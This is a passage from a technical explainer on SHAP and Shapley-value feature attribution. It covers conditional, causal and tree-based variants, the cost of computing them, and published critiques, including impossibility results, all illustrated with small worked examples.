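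C(S) is the set of records similar to the target on every feature in S. In the copy example, when only x₂ is known, every record in C(S) is (1, 1), so v is 1 and each feature gets 1/4. When every feature is categorical and "similar" means equal, cohort Shapley gives the same values as conditional expectations computed from the observed frequencies.

One impossible combination of feature values is enough to give credit to an unused feature. Mase and colleagues consider the model x₁ − 2x₂, with three features that can each be 0 or 1. If all eight combinations are equally common, the credits for the case (0, 0, 0) are −0.5, 1 and 0. If (1, 1, 0) can't occur and the other seven are equally common, the credits become about −0.55, 0.95 and 0.03. x₃ gets credit because it now carries a little information about x₁ and x₂, even though the model still doesn't use it.

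The user has to decide what counts as similar, which is harder for an age than for a yes-or-no answer. A strict rule may leave only the target itself after a few features have been added, so the remaining features add nothing, while a loose rule mixes in people with quite different values. Mase and colleagues accept that such cut-offs can seem arbitrary, but think a reader can inspect them more easily than a neural network that generates replacement values. A version of SHAP for decision trees also avoids made-up records by averaging over the leaves that fit the known features, but the trees then determine who counts as similar.

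### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues proposed a compromise in a 2020 paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* Rozenfeld summarises it as using marginal expectations to explain a model and conditional expectations to explore relationships in the data.

This works well for many questions. Imagine a lender whose model uses an applicant's postcode but never their race. An applicant who wants to know which answers on the form affected the decision needs a method that gives race a value of zero. Mase and colleagues note that it would be bad advice to tell someone to change a feature the model ignores to qualify for a loan. But an auditor may want to know whether the predictions differ by race through features associated with it, and a value of zero would hide any such difference. Cohort Shapley can help the auditor even without access to the model. Mase and colleagues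 apply it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They can estimate the importance of race from the tool's predictions, although race isn't one of its inputs.

Frye and colleagues' census experiment shows the same difference. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. With marginal expectations, marital status was more important than relationship, a feature with values such as "husband". With conditional expectations, the two were equally important because they are so closely correlated that either one reveals much of what the other does. The marginal result is more useful to an engineer who wants to know which field the network depends on directly.

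Rozenfeld rejects the compromise. He shows that with two features, the conditional SHAP values are the average of two causal accounts, one in which x₁ causes x₂ and one in which x₂ causes x₁. He concludes that conditional expectations treat correlation as causation and that nobody should use them when features are correlated. His result is a good reason not to read the values causally, but it doesn't rule out Aas and colleagues' use of them, because a feature can help someone predict the model's output without causing it.

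The slogan has two other weaknesses. First, being true to the model includes reflecting its outputs for inputs that never occur, such as the 11 above, and a user who cares only about real patients may not want that. Second, conditional SHAP values aren't purely about the data, since v is still an average of the model's outputs. If the model predicts illness badly, its SHAP values describe those bad predictions, however carefully we estimate the conditional expectations.

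### Adding causal knowledge

Neither expectation shows whether x₁ causes x₂, x₂ causes x₁, or something else causes both. Frye and colleagues' method and the one in *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) let the researcher supply that information.

Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which known causes enter before their effects. They use conditional expectations for v and can give different amounts to two features that contribute equally. The researcher needs only a partial causal order. In the census experiment, Frye and colleagues put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, which accounted for roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. Because sex entered before marital status, occupation and working hours, it received credit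 for the information it carries about them.

The order can also be reversed. To check a university's admissions model for discrimination, a researcher could add the applicant's chosen department before gender, so that gender gets credit only for what it adds once we know the department. This is the right test if we think it is fair for gender to affect admission through the choice of department but not in other ways.

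Causal Shapley values keep every order of the features and change the value function v instead. Heskes and colleagues use the same do-operator as Janzing and colleagues, but apply it to the real-world property rather than to the model's input. When we set a feature, the missing features it affects change too, while the others stay as they were.

For the copy example, the table compares the credit that the methods give x₂, the feature the model never reads, in the case (1, 1). The total credit is 1/2 in every cell, and x₁ gets the rest.

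| Why x₂ equals x₁ | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Something else causes both | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 in the world also sets x₁ to 1, and the model reads x₁. If x₁ causes x₂, or a third thing causes both, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁. Asymmetric values go wrong in the last row, where a third thing causes both. Neither feature comes before the other, so the method averages over both orders, and the conditional expectation gives x₂ credit for a correlation it didn't cause.

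Heskes and colleagues also split each feature's contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in expected output when we put the feature's value into the model but keep the distribution of the missing features as it was. The indirect effect is the further change when we update that distribution to reflect the feature's causal effect on them. Suppose x₂ causes x₁ and x₂ enters first with the value 1. The model doesn't read x₂, so the direct effect is 0. Updating the distribution of x₁ raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, so the indirect effect is 1/2. If x₂ enters second, x₁ is already fixed and both effects are 0. Averaged over the two orders, the direct effect of x₂ is 0 and its indirect effect is 1/4. Marginal expectations never update the distribution of the missing features, so they include only direct effects.

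To compute causal Shapley values, a researcher needs a partial causal order, as in the asymmetric method. For any group of correlated features with no order among them, the researcher must also specify whether they share a common cause or affect each other. Setting one feature changes the rest of the group if they affect each other, but not if they share a common cause. Heskes and colleagues then estimate the necessary distributions from the training data.

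The researchers compared the three methods on a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date and the weather. They assumed that the season affects the weather and chose two days in 2012 with temperatures of about 13 °C, one in October and one in December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. Marginal expectations explained both predictions in much the same way, mostly by the temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season. Causal Shapley values gave credit to both the season and the temperature and explained the two days differently, which makes sense because 13 °C is mild for December but cool for October.

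The causal explanation isn't obviously better. Heskes and colleagues support it with psychological research on how people explain events, but they didn't test it on users, and they call for studies that would. Their example is unusually easy, because the season clearly affects the temperature. For obesity and sleep apnoea, which they also discuss, a researcher might assume a shared genetic cause or an effect in both directions, and the credits would depend on that assumption.

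Asymmetric values are particularly sensitive to such choices. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, is present. For an output of 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4, because knowing either feature alone leaves the expected output at 1/2. If we declare that x₁ comes before x₂, the asymmetric values become 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂, even if x₁ has no effect on x₂, while the causal values stay at 1/4 each.

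### A test with known equations

In most applications, nobody knows the true relationships well enough to check an explanation against them. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection in a fluid. The system circles within one of two lobes and sometimes crosses to the other. Near the crossing, a tiny change in its state can determine which lobe it enters next.

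Higgs and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast the system's three variables a short time ahead. It explained 99.99% of their variance on test data. They then applied seven explanation methods to the network, including SHAP, and built reference explanations from the equations without using the network. Because the methods measure different things, the researchers built one reference for methods that measure the effect of a small change, and others for methods that divide up a prediction. SHAP, which is of the second kind, explained how each forecast differed from the forecast for the system's average state.

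The explanations grouped by the question they were built to answer. All but one of the methods that divide up a prediction produced magnitudes that correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with those of their own reference. The correlations with the reference for a different way of dividing it up were only 0.19 to 0.33. Some disagreements between explanation methods therefore come from differences in the questions they answer, not from errors.

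More surprisingly, the network's explanations could differ most from the references inside the lobes, where its forecasts were most accurate. Higgs and colleagues suggest that errors grow slowly there, so a network can depend on its inputs in the wrong way and still forecast well. Near the crossing, where forecasting is harder, the network's dependence on its inputs was closer to that of the real system. SHAP values that correctly describe an accurate model can therefore still misdescribe the system it predicts.

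The experiment doesn't show which expectation to use. Higgs and colleagues filled in missing features with values from a single average state, so their version of SHAP runs the network on combinations that the system may never reach. They didn't test conditional or causal versions. SHAP may also disagree with its reference partly because it averages over sets of features, while the reference follows a straight path from the average state to the actual one.

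## A model of mortality risk: what SHAP values cost to compute

The examples so far had two or three features, so we could list v for every set of them. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, applied SHAP to a model with 79 features. Their data came from NHANES I, a US health survey, and a follow-up study of its participants. They used the records of 14,407 participants to predict the risk of death over twenty years.

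The model consists of gradient boosted trees. A decision tree sends each record left or right at a series of splits, such as age above or below 60, and returns the number in the leaf where the record ends up. Boosting adds up the outputs of many such trees, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions* (Chen, 2022), the doctoral thesis of one of the authors, reports that boosted trees outperformed linear regression and neural networks on these data.

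Each person's explanation is a list of 79 SHAP values that add up to the difference between that person's predicted risk and the average prediction. Lundberg and colleagues plotted these lists together for the whole dataset. Being male raised the predicted risk. Many medical tests had little effect on most people's predictions but greatly raised the predicted risk for a few. Chen takes this to mean that there are many ways to die abnormally early but few ways to live abnormally long. Averaging over patients would hide this pattern, since a test that adds 2 points for one patient in a hundred and nothing for the others averages only 0.02 points.

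The researchers also used a version of the Shapley value that assigns credit to pairs of features, which separates the interaction between age and sex from the rest of their effects. The difference in predicted risk between men and women was largest at age 60. The researchers suggest that men's higher rate of cardiovascular deaths around that age could explain this, though the SHAP values show only the pattern in the model's predictions.

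### Counting the model runs

Suppose a model has 20 features and we fill in the missing ones with values from 100 background records. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets of features, and each needs 100 runs of the model, so explaining one prediction takes about 105 million runs. Each extra feature doubles that number. With 79 features, it is about 6 × 10²⁵. At a billion runs per second, explaining the prediction for just one of the 14,407 people would take about two billion years.

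We can avoid this by averaging over a random sample of the orders in which the features can enter, instead of all of them. In permutation sampling, we pick a random order and a random background record, replace the record's values one at a time with the patient's, and note how much the output changes at each step. With 79 features, this takes 80 runs and gives one marginal contribution for every feature, so a thousand orders take 80,000 runs. The changes within each order add up to the difference between the patient's output and the background record's, so the averages add up to the difference between the patient's output and the average output of the sampled background records.

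The averages still contain sampling error. In the quiz with scores of 5, 4 and 0, Adam adds $5 if he comes before Ben and $1 if he comes after, so his contribution is always $2 away from its average of $3. The typical error after m random orders is 2/√m dollars, which is 20 cents for 100 orders. We would need 10,000 orders to reduce it to 2 cents.

We can reduce the sampling error by following each random order with its reverse. Adam comes before Ben in one and after him in the other, so each pair of orders gives exactly $3. This removes the error when features interact only in pairs, but some can remain when three or more features interact. We can also take more samples for the features whose contributions vary most. Carl adds nothing in any order, so we don't need to keep sampling him.

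### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates all the SHAP values together by fitting a linear regression. The data points are sets of features, and the regression tries to predict v(S) by adding up one coefficient for each feature in S:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \sum_{S} W(S)\Bigl(\beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\beta_i - v(S)\Bigr)^2, \qquad W(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

With these weights, the coefficients β₁ to βₙ are exactly the Shapley values if we include every set. For the empty set and the full set, the denominator of W is zero, so the weight is infinite and even a tiny error there would make the total error infinite. Kernel SHAP therefore treats these two sets as constraints that the regression must satisfy exactly:

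$$\beta_0 = v(\emptyset), \qquad \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in N} \beta_i = v(N)$$

Together they give local accuracy.

We can check this on the quiz. Let a, b and c be the credits of Adam, Ben and Carl. The constraints are β₀ = 0 and a + b + c = 5. The other six sets all have a weight of 1/3, and after using the constraints to simplify, the sum of their squared errors is

$$(a-5)^2 + (a-1)^2 + (b-4)^2 + b^2 + 2c^2$$

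This is smallest when a is midway between 5 and 1, b is midway between 4 and 0, and c is 0. The credits are then $3, $2 and $0, as before.

With more features, Kernel SHAP samples the sets according to their weights. For 79 features, the sets with one member have a total weight of 1, while the far more numerous sets with 39 members have a total weight of 0.05. The sample therefore contains mostly very small and very large sets, which show what a feature does almost alone or when almost every other feature is present.

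*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a 2022 survey by Chen, Covert and colleagues, has the same title as the thesis. The researchers compared several samplers on boosted-tree models, for which they could compute the exact answers. On a diabetes dataset with 10 features and on NHANES data with 79, the best was a version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each sampled set with its complement, much as we paired each order with its reverse. On a dataset about blogs with 280 features, methods that take more samples for features whose contributions vary more did better. The researchers suspected the reason was that large datasets contain many features that hardly matter. To test this, they added 100 useless features to the diabetes data, and the methods that adjust their sampling slowed down least.

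Sampling is often practical for explaining one prediction, but explaining a whole dataset takes far more computation. Chen estimates that producing low-variance versions of the mortality paper's results by sampling would have taken years of processor time even on its smallest dataset, especially for the interactions. FastSHAP does most of the computation in advance by training a second neural network to output SHAP values directly. It then produces explanations quickly, but their accuracy depends on how well the second network has learned.

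### Tree SHAP on a small tree

We can calculate SHAP values for tree models without sampling. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the preprint of the mortality paper, presented the first algorithm to do this in polynomial time, so the running time doesn't double with each added feature.

An invented decision tree predicts a risk score from age and systolic blood pressure. Anyone under 60 scores 2. People aged 60 or over score 6 if their blood pressure is below 140 and 10 otherwise. We want to explain the score of 10 for a 70-year-old with a blood pressure of 150. Our single background record is a 45-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 and a score of 2.

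Running the tree on every mixture of the two records is easy here, but Tree SHAP goes through the leaves instead. For each leaf, it finds which features must come from the patient and which from the background record for the mixture to end up there:

| Leaf | Score | Age from | Blood pressure from | Credit to age | Credit to blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 2 | Background | Either | −2 | 0 |
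| 60 or over, below 140 | 6 | Patient | Background | +3 | −3 |
| 60 or over, 140 or above | 10 | Patient | Patient | +5 | +5 |
| **SHAP value** | | | | **6** | **2** |

To get the credits, treat each leaf as a small game that pays its score w when the mixture reaches it and nothing otherwise. Suppose this requires a particular features from the patient and b from the background record. As we replace background values with the patient's, one of the a features adds w if it is the last of them to enter and none of the b has entered yet. One of the b features takes w away if it is the first of them to enter and all of the a are already in. Counting the orders in which this happens gives

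$$\text{each of the } a:\; +w\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}, \qquad \text{each of the } b:\; -w\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

For the middle leaf, a and b are both 1 and w is 6, so age gets 3 and blood pressure −3. A feature that doesn't affect whether the mixture reaches the leaf gets nothing from it. The tree's output is the sum of these small games, and Shapley values are additive, so we can add up each feature's credits from all the leaves, and from all the trees in a boosted model.

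Chen's algorithm does this in one pass through the tree, so its running time is proportional to the number of nodes (the splits and leaves) times the number of background records. With 100 background records, a model of 1,000 trees with 31 nodes each needs about 3 million steps per prediction, whether it has 20 features or 79.

### Training counts or background data

Another version of Tree SHAP uses no background records. When it reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training records went each way. Its running time is proportional to LH² for a tree with L leaves and depth H.

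The two versions compute different quantities. Suppose the training data contain 100 people, 50 of them under 60. Ten of the younger people and 40 of the older ones have a blood pressure of 140 or above. The table gives v for the same patient when we know only whether each feature is above or below its cut-off. The last column gives the true conditional expectations for comparison.

| Known | Training counts | Background data | Conditional |
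|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Age | 9.2 | 8 | 9.2 |
| Blood pressure | 6 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **SHAP value of age** | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| **SHAP value of blood pressure** | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

With background data, Tree SHAP calculates the marginal expectation exactly. Chen and colleagues describe the version that uses training counts as a biased estimate of the conditional expectation. The third row shows the bias. Four out of five people with high blood pressure are 60 or over, so knowing that the patient has high blood pressure should make us expect a high score. But the tree splits on age first, and the counts at that split include everyone, so the method still treats the two age groups as equally likely. In this example, the training counts give values further from the conditional values than the background data do.

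Using training counts also makes the explanation depend on how the tree is arranged. We could split on blood pressure first and then on age, and every person would still get the same score. But with training counts, our patient's SHAP values would change from 3.8 to 2.0 for age and from 0.6 to 2.4 for blood pressure, so blood pressure would look more important than age. The values based on background data would stay the same, because that version depends only on the model's outputs.

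An older shortcut, the Saabas method, depends even more on the arrangement of the tree. It follows the patient's path and credits the feature at each split with the change in the average score. In the original tree, the average goes from 5.6 to 9.2 at the split on age and then to 10, so age gets 3.6 and blood pressure 0.8. These contributions reflect only one order of the features, the order along the path. Chen shows that when a model requires several conditions to hold at once, the method gives much less credit to those near the top of the tree, even though all the conditions matter equally. It can also give a feature less credit when the model is changed to depend on it more.

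### Choosing the background data

Even when the calculation is exact, the SHAP values depend on the background records. With one record, the 45-year-old above, age got 6 and blood pressure 2. With all 100 training records, they got 3.2 and 1.2, which are the averages of the values we would get from using each record separately:

| Background record | Share of records | Age | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
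| Under 60, below 140 | 40% | 6 | 2 |
| Under 60, 140 or above | 10% | 8 | 0 |
| 60 or over, below 140 | 10% | 0 | 4 |
| 60 or over, 140 or above | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **3.2** | **1.2** |

If we draw the records at random from a large population with these proportions, the SHAP value of age will typically be off by about 1 with 10 records, 0.3 with 100 and 0.1 with 1,000. Running Tree SHAP again on the same records wouldn't reveal this error, because it would return the same values. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing a large background sample at random. For a small one, they suggest k-means clustering, which groups similar records and so helps the sample cover the whole range of the data.

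Changing the background population also changes the question that SHAP values answer. If we compare our patient only with people aged 60 or over, age gets a SHAP value of 0 and blood pressure gets 0.8. These are the right values for a doctor who wants to know why this patient's score is high for an older person, but they don't mean the model ignores age. Chen and colleagues make the same point about comparing an older man with other older men.

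### Why neural networks are harder

Tree SHAP is fast because a tree divides its inputs among a manageable number of leaves. Neural networks have no such shortcut in general. For example, a network could take n yes-or-no inputs and return 1 when they satisfy some logical formula and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no. By local accuracy, the SHAP values for any case add up to its output minus the average output, so if we could calculate them quickly, we could also find the average quickly. Multiplying that average by 2ⁿ would give the number of combinations that satisfy the formula. This counting problem is #P-hard, and nobody knows a method that solves it quickly for every formula.

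Van den Broeck and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this connection. When features are independent, computing exact SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output. This is easy for linear regression and decision trees, but #P-hard for neural networks and even for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a curve. If the features depend on one another and v is the conditional expectation, exact computation can be intractable even for extremely simple models, including trees. This helps explain why the version of Tree SHAP that uses training counts only approximates these values.

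Arenas and colleagues (2023) studied models made of logical operations, again with independent features. They found a fast exact method for a class of circuits that includes decision trees, and proved that the problem is #P-hard without the restrictions that define the class. They also showed, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no fast method can guarantee an estimate within a small percentage of the true value for some simple formulas. Sampling can still keep the absolute error small, but that helps little when the true value is tiny.

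These results are about the worst case. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified SHAP* that fast calculation may still be possible for particular networks. They present an algorithm that exploits this possibility, using techniques for proving that a network's output stays within certain limits whenever its inputs do.

The algorithm puts many sets of features into one group and calculates a lower and an upper bound on a feature's marginal contribution for the whole group. It then multiplies each bound by the group's total weight and adds up the results. In the quiz, Adam contributes between 1 and 5 to any set of men, so his Shapley value must also be between 1 and 5. We can narrow this range by separating the sets with Ben from those without him. Each half has a total weight of 1/2. Adam always adds 1 in the first half and 5 in the second, so his value is exactly 3, and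 we don't need to consider whether Carl is present. In a network, the algorithm keeps splitting the groups until the bounds are close enough or meet.

Boetius and colleagues compared Verified SHAP with a program that goes through every set of features, using 100 background records and a time limit of ten minutes. The program was faster for networks with up to 20 features but ran out of memory beyond that. Verified SHAP found exact values for networks with up to 25 features, taking a median of 316 seconds at that size. With 30 features, it took 322 seconds to bound the values to within 1% of the network's output, and with 60 features it bounded them to within 10% in 13 seconds. When 60 features share the credit, a 10% margin may be too wide to show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

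The difficulty depends on more than the number of features. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, Boetius and colleagues divided an image into 64 squares and found the exact values in 34 seconds, because v was the same for many sets of squares. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, the algorithm couldn't find tight bounds.

Exact values also make it possible to test samplers on larger networks. Kernel SHAP takes less time than Verified SHAP to produce one estimate, but a single estimate doesn't show how large its error is. On a dataset about mushrooms, running Kernel SHAP 100 times at the largest sample size that fitted in memory took 346 seconds, and the results were still less accurate than the exact values, which Verified SHAP found in 25 seconds.

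Boetius and colleagues also tested two samplers from 2025, measuring their mean squared error over 100 runs on each of three datasets. Leverage SHAP, which fits the same regression as Kernel SHAP but samples every set size with equal probability, had smaller errors than Kernel SHAP. TreeMSR fits a tree model to the sampled values of v, calculates that model's SHAP values exactly and then corrects for the tree model's errors. Its accuracy varied widely between datasets, a weakness that its developers' tests on tree models hadn't revealed.

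## A two-feature model: what a SHAP value of zero means

Even an exact SHAP value can be zero for the feature that determines a prediction. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, show this with a small regression tree (a decision tree that returns numbers). The tree has two features, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. All four inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent, and marginal and conditional expectations give the same results. We want to explain the output of 1 at (1, 1).

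| Known features | Possible outputs | v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, −1/2, 3/2 | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1, 3/2 | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The SHAP values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[(1 - \tfrac34) + (1 - \tfrac54)\right] = \tfrac12\left[\tfrac14 - \tfrac14\right] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left[(\tfrac54 - \tfrac34) + (1 - 1)\right] = \tfrac14$$

Adding x₁ raises the expected output by 1/4 if it enters first and lowers it by 1/4 if it enters second, so its SHAP value, the average of the two, is zero. Equivalently, x₁ has a separate effect of 1/4, and its half of the −1/2 interaction with x₂ cancels that effect. Yet x₁ = 1 is enough to fix the output at 1, whatever the value of x₂.

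The leave-one-out effects are −1/4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so here a single ablation identifies the feature that matters. But leave-one-out effects can also cancel to zero for a feature that matters. If x₁ had three equally likely values that gave outputs of 0, 1 and 2, removing it from a case with an output of 1 would leave the expected output at 1, even though changing x₁ would change the output.

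### Relevant features and corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues want a feature's score to be zero only if the feature is irrelevant, and they define relevance by logic instead of averages. A set of features guarantees the output if the model returns the same output whenever those features keep their values, whatever the others do. With x* as the case we want to explain, S guarantees the output if

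$$x_S = x^*_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x^*) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

A set of this kind is minimal if we can't drop any feature from it without losing the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set. In the tree, the only minimal set is {x₁}, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ isn't.

Relevance also differs from the leave-one-out effect. In the alarm that sounds if either of its two sensors fires, each firing sensor is enough to guarantee the sound. When both fire, both are therefore relevant, although removing just one has no effect.

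To get their corrected score, Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and replace v:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ guarantees the output} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the tree, v is 1 for {x₁} and for both features together, and 0 otherwise. The corrected scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In general, a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores also work for outputs that aren't numbers, such as species names, because they depend only on whether two outputs are the same.

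But corrected scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They would also stay the same if the outputs at x₁ = 0 were −500 and 1,500. Like ordinary Shapley values, they also don't show which of the two earlier alarms has a backup.

For numerical outputs, the user must also decide how large a change counts as a difference. In the tree, any threshold below 1/2 gives the scores above. At a threshold of 1/2, outputs of 1 and 3/2 count as the same, so x₂ = 1 is also enough to guarantee the output, and each feature gets a score of 1/2.

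Checking every possible input is often too slow for a complicated model. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* describes a tool, nuSHAP, that can instead check the guarantee on a sample of inputs, such as the training data. Using a sample can bring back the problem the guarantee was meant to solve. In the earlier example, the model returns x₁, and x₂ is always a copy of x₁ in the training data. Since x₂ = 1 always comes with an output of 1 in that data, x₂ would get half the credit even though the model never uses it.

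The same paper compares nuSHAP's feature rankings with SHAP's, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on census data and 0 on images of handwritten digits. The paper concludes that the two sets of results have essentially no correlation. That is too strong for the iris data, although rankings of only four features overlap a good deal by chance. Low overlap doesn't show which ranking is more useful, and we would expect it from tools that measure different things.

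The cancellation also occurs in models other than a two-feature tree. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute SHAP value. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, extend such examples to classifiers with more than two classes and features with more than two values. Létoffé and colleagues later constructed a model with continuous inputs and an output that never jumps. At (1, 1), x₁ again fixes the output but has a SHAP value of 0, while x₂ has a SHAP value of 1/2. These examples show that exact SHAP values can mislead in many kinds of model, but not how often they do so in models people use.

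### Dividing a distance from the average

A defender of SHAP can reply, as with Kumar and colleagues' examples, that SHAP divides the difference between the output and the average output (1/4 in the tree) among the features, and was never meant to show which change would alter the prediction. On this view, relevance and SHAP values measure different things and need not agree.

Huang and Marques-Silva consider this objection and accept that a difference between two measures is not necessarily a problem. But they argue that any measure of importance should assign zero to irrelevant features and a nonzero value to relevant ones. In support, they prove that a minimal set of changes that alters a prediction never includes an irrelevant feature. For example, changing the output at (1, 1) requires changing x₁ but not x₂.

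But x₂ matters to someone thinking of changing x₁. Switching x₁ to 0 raises the output by 1/2 at (1, 1) but lowers it by 3/2 at (1, 0). The corrected score of x₂ is 0 at both points, so it too can mislead someone who takes zero to mean that a feature isn't worth knowing.

The defence is right about what SHAP computes, which means that a SHAP value of zero is not evidence that a feature has no effect. Some readers have treated it as such evidence, an interpretation that Létoffé and colleagues trace to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper.

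*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a more consequential example. Liu and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to study the rules for which patients can join cancer trials. They concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio for survival, which compares death rates between treatment groups. But as the tree shows, a value of zero could also come from effects that cancel. Liu and colleagues may still be right about any particular rule, but to check, they would need to drop it and recalculate the ratio.

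### Two models with the same SHAP value

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the difficulty extends beyond values of zero. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is local accuracy with the average output as the base value. Linearity means that when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP with marginal expectations meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the case. SHAP with conditional expectations can violate linearity because it gives credit to the copied feature, whose own function is always zero.

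The theorem concerns a user who sees only a feature's attribution and wants to know how the model responds to small changes in that feature. Suppose two risk models use only a patient's age, and both give a 60-year-old a score of 10. Between the ages of 55 and 65, the score rises by one point a year in the first model and falls by one point a year in the second. The background record is for a 40-year-old, who scores 4 in both models. By completeness, age has a SHAP value of 10 − 4 = 6 in both. Someone who sees only the 6 can't tell whether the score will rise or fall when the patient turns 61.

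Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a hypothesis test. Let the null hypothesis be that the score rises with age and the alternative that it falls. The test's specificity is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that they reject it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit each hypothesis. A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 1/2 for each. The theorem states that no test based on a complete and linear attribution can beat guessing:

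$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The user sees a 6 for both risk models, so the user must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability, p, in each case. Specificity is then at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p.

The general proof constructs such a pair for any two local behaviours and any attribution. It starts with each behaviour near the case and adjusts the model's output further away until the average gives the chosen attribution. Linearity extends this to models with many inputs, because if a model depends only on age, age must get the same attribution it would get as the only feature.

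The construction needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the case, and some of the background data must lie outside the range of small changes the user asks about, so that there is something further away to adjust. Second, the class of possible models must include models that combine any local behaviour of interest with different straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

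Both the Shapley value and the leave-one-out effect compare the patient with someone much younger, while the question is about someone slightly older. Averaging over sets of features doesn't cause this mismatch. In a model that uses only one feature, the two measures are equal, so replacing the patient's age with 40 would also give 6 for both risk models.

The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear. The user can then recover the weight of age by dividing its SHAP value by the patient's distance from the average age, unless that distance is zero. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, the model's slope at the case, perfectly identifies whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. The theorem has no bearing on whether SHAP correctly divides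 the prediction's distance from the average prediction among the features.

Because specificity and sensitivity refer to the worst case, the theorem does not show how often SHAP misleads in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues give one average-case result, for a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. Under a condition on the background data, the attribution at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope in a quarter to a half of cases.

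### Tests on trained networks

The methods might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran tests on eight standard datasets. Five were tables on subjects such as wine, credit applications and the age of abalone, and three contained images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and computed attributions for 20 test examples. To find the correct answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and ran the network on the changed inputs.

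They used the attributions for two tasks. In the recourse task, the user decides whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, which a loan applicant might want to know. In the spurious-feature task, the user decides whether the output is unusually sensitive to a feature that the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

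These results are weaker evidence than the theorem, because they depend on how the researchers read the attributions. In the recourse task, they assumed that a larger SHAP value meant raising the feature would increase the output. That reading fails even for the earlier linear risk model, in which a 40-year-old has a SHAP value of −20 for age, but getting older still raises the score. The spurious-feature task used only the size of the value, which in that model is 0 for someone of average age, even though age affects the score. Bilodeau and colleagues note that other researchers have read SHAP values in the same way, so the tests are relevant to practice. But the tests don't show how well users would do if they also considered how far each feature is from its average.

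### Running the model at other values

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model to find out. For the two risk models, we only need to change the age to 61 and see whether the score is 11 or 9. For the two-feature tree, we can run all four inputs.

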